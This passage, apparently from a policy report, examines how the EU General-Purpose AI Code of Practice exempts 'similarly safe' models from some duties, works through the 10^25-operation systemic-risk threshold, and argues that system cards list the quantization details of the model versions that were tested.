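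The Code also relaxes some requirements for models that resemble one already assessed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt from publishing summaries of their safety reports. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from independent outside evaluation, with similarity judged partly by comparable benchmark performance. A compressed copy could easily match its original on benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning. If those benchmarks were enough to qualify it, the exemption would repeat the shortcut that failed in Kadadekar's audit. Benchmarks that included a paired test of refusals would be much better evidence.

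Most of the models in these audits are too small to fall under the safety chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 3 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

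Users of a model of any size can apply published test results only if the developer states which version it tested. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, would need to list the number format, the conversion method and its settings, and the program that ran the model. "4-bit" alone is not enough, since some of Kaya's 4-bit builds of the same model shifted and others did not. Third parties often make these builds with a single command, so the developer's system card may not cover them. In that case, whoever publishes the build is in the best position to run the comparison.
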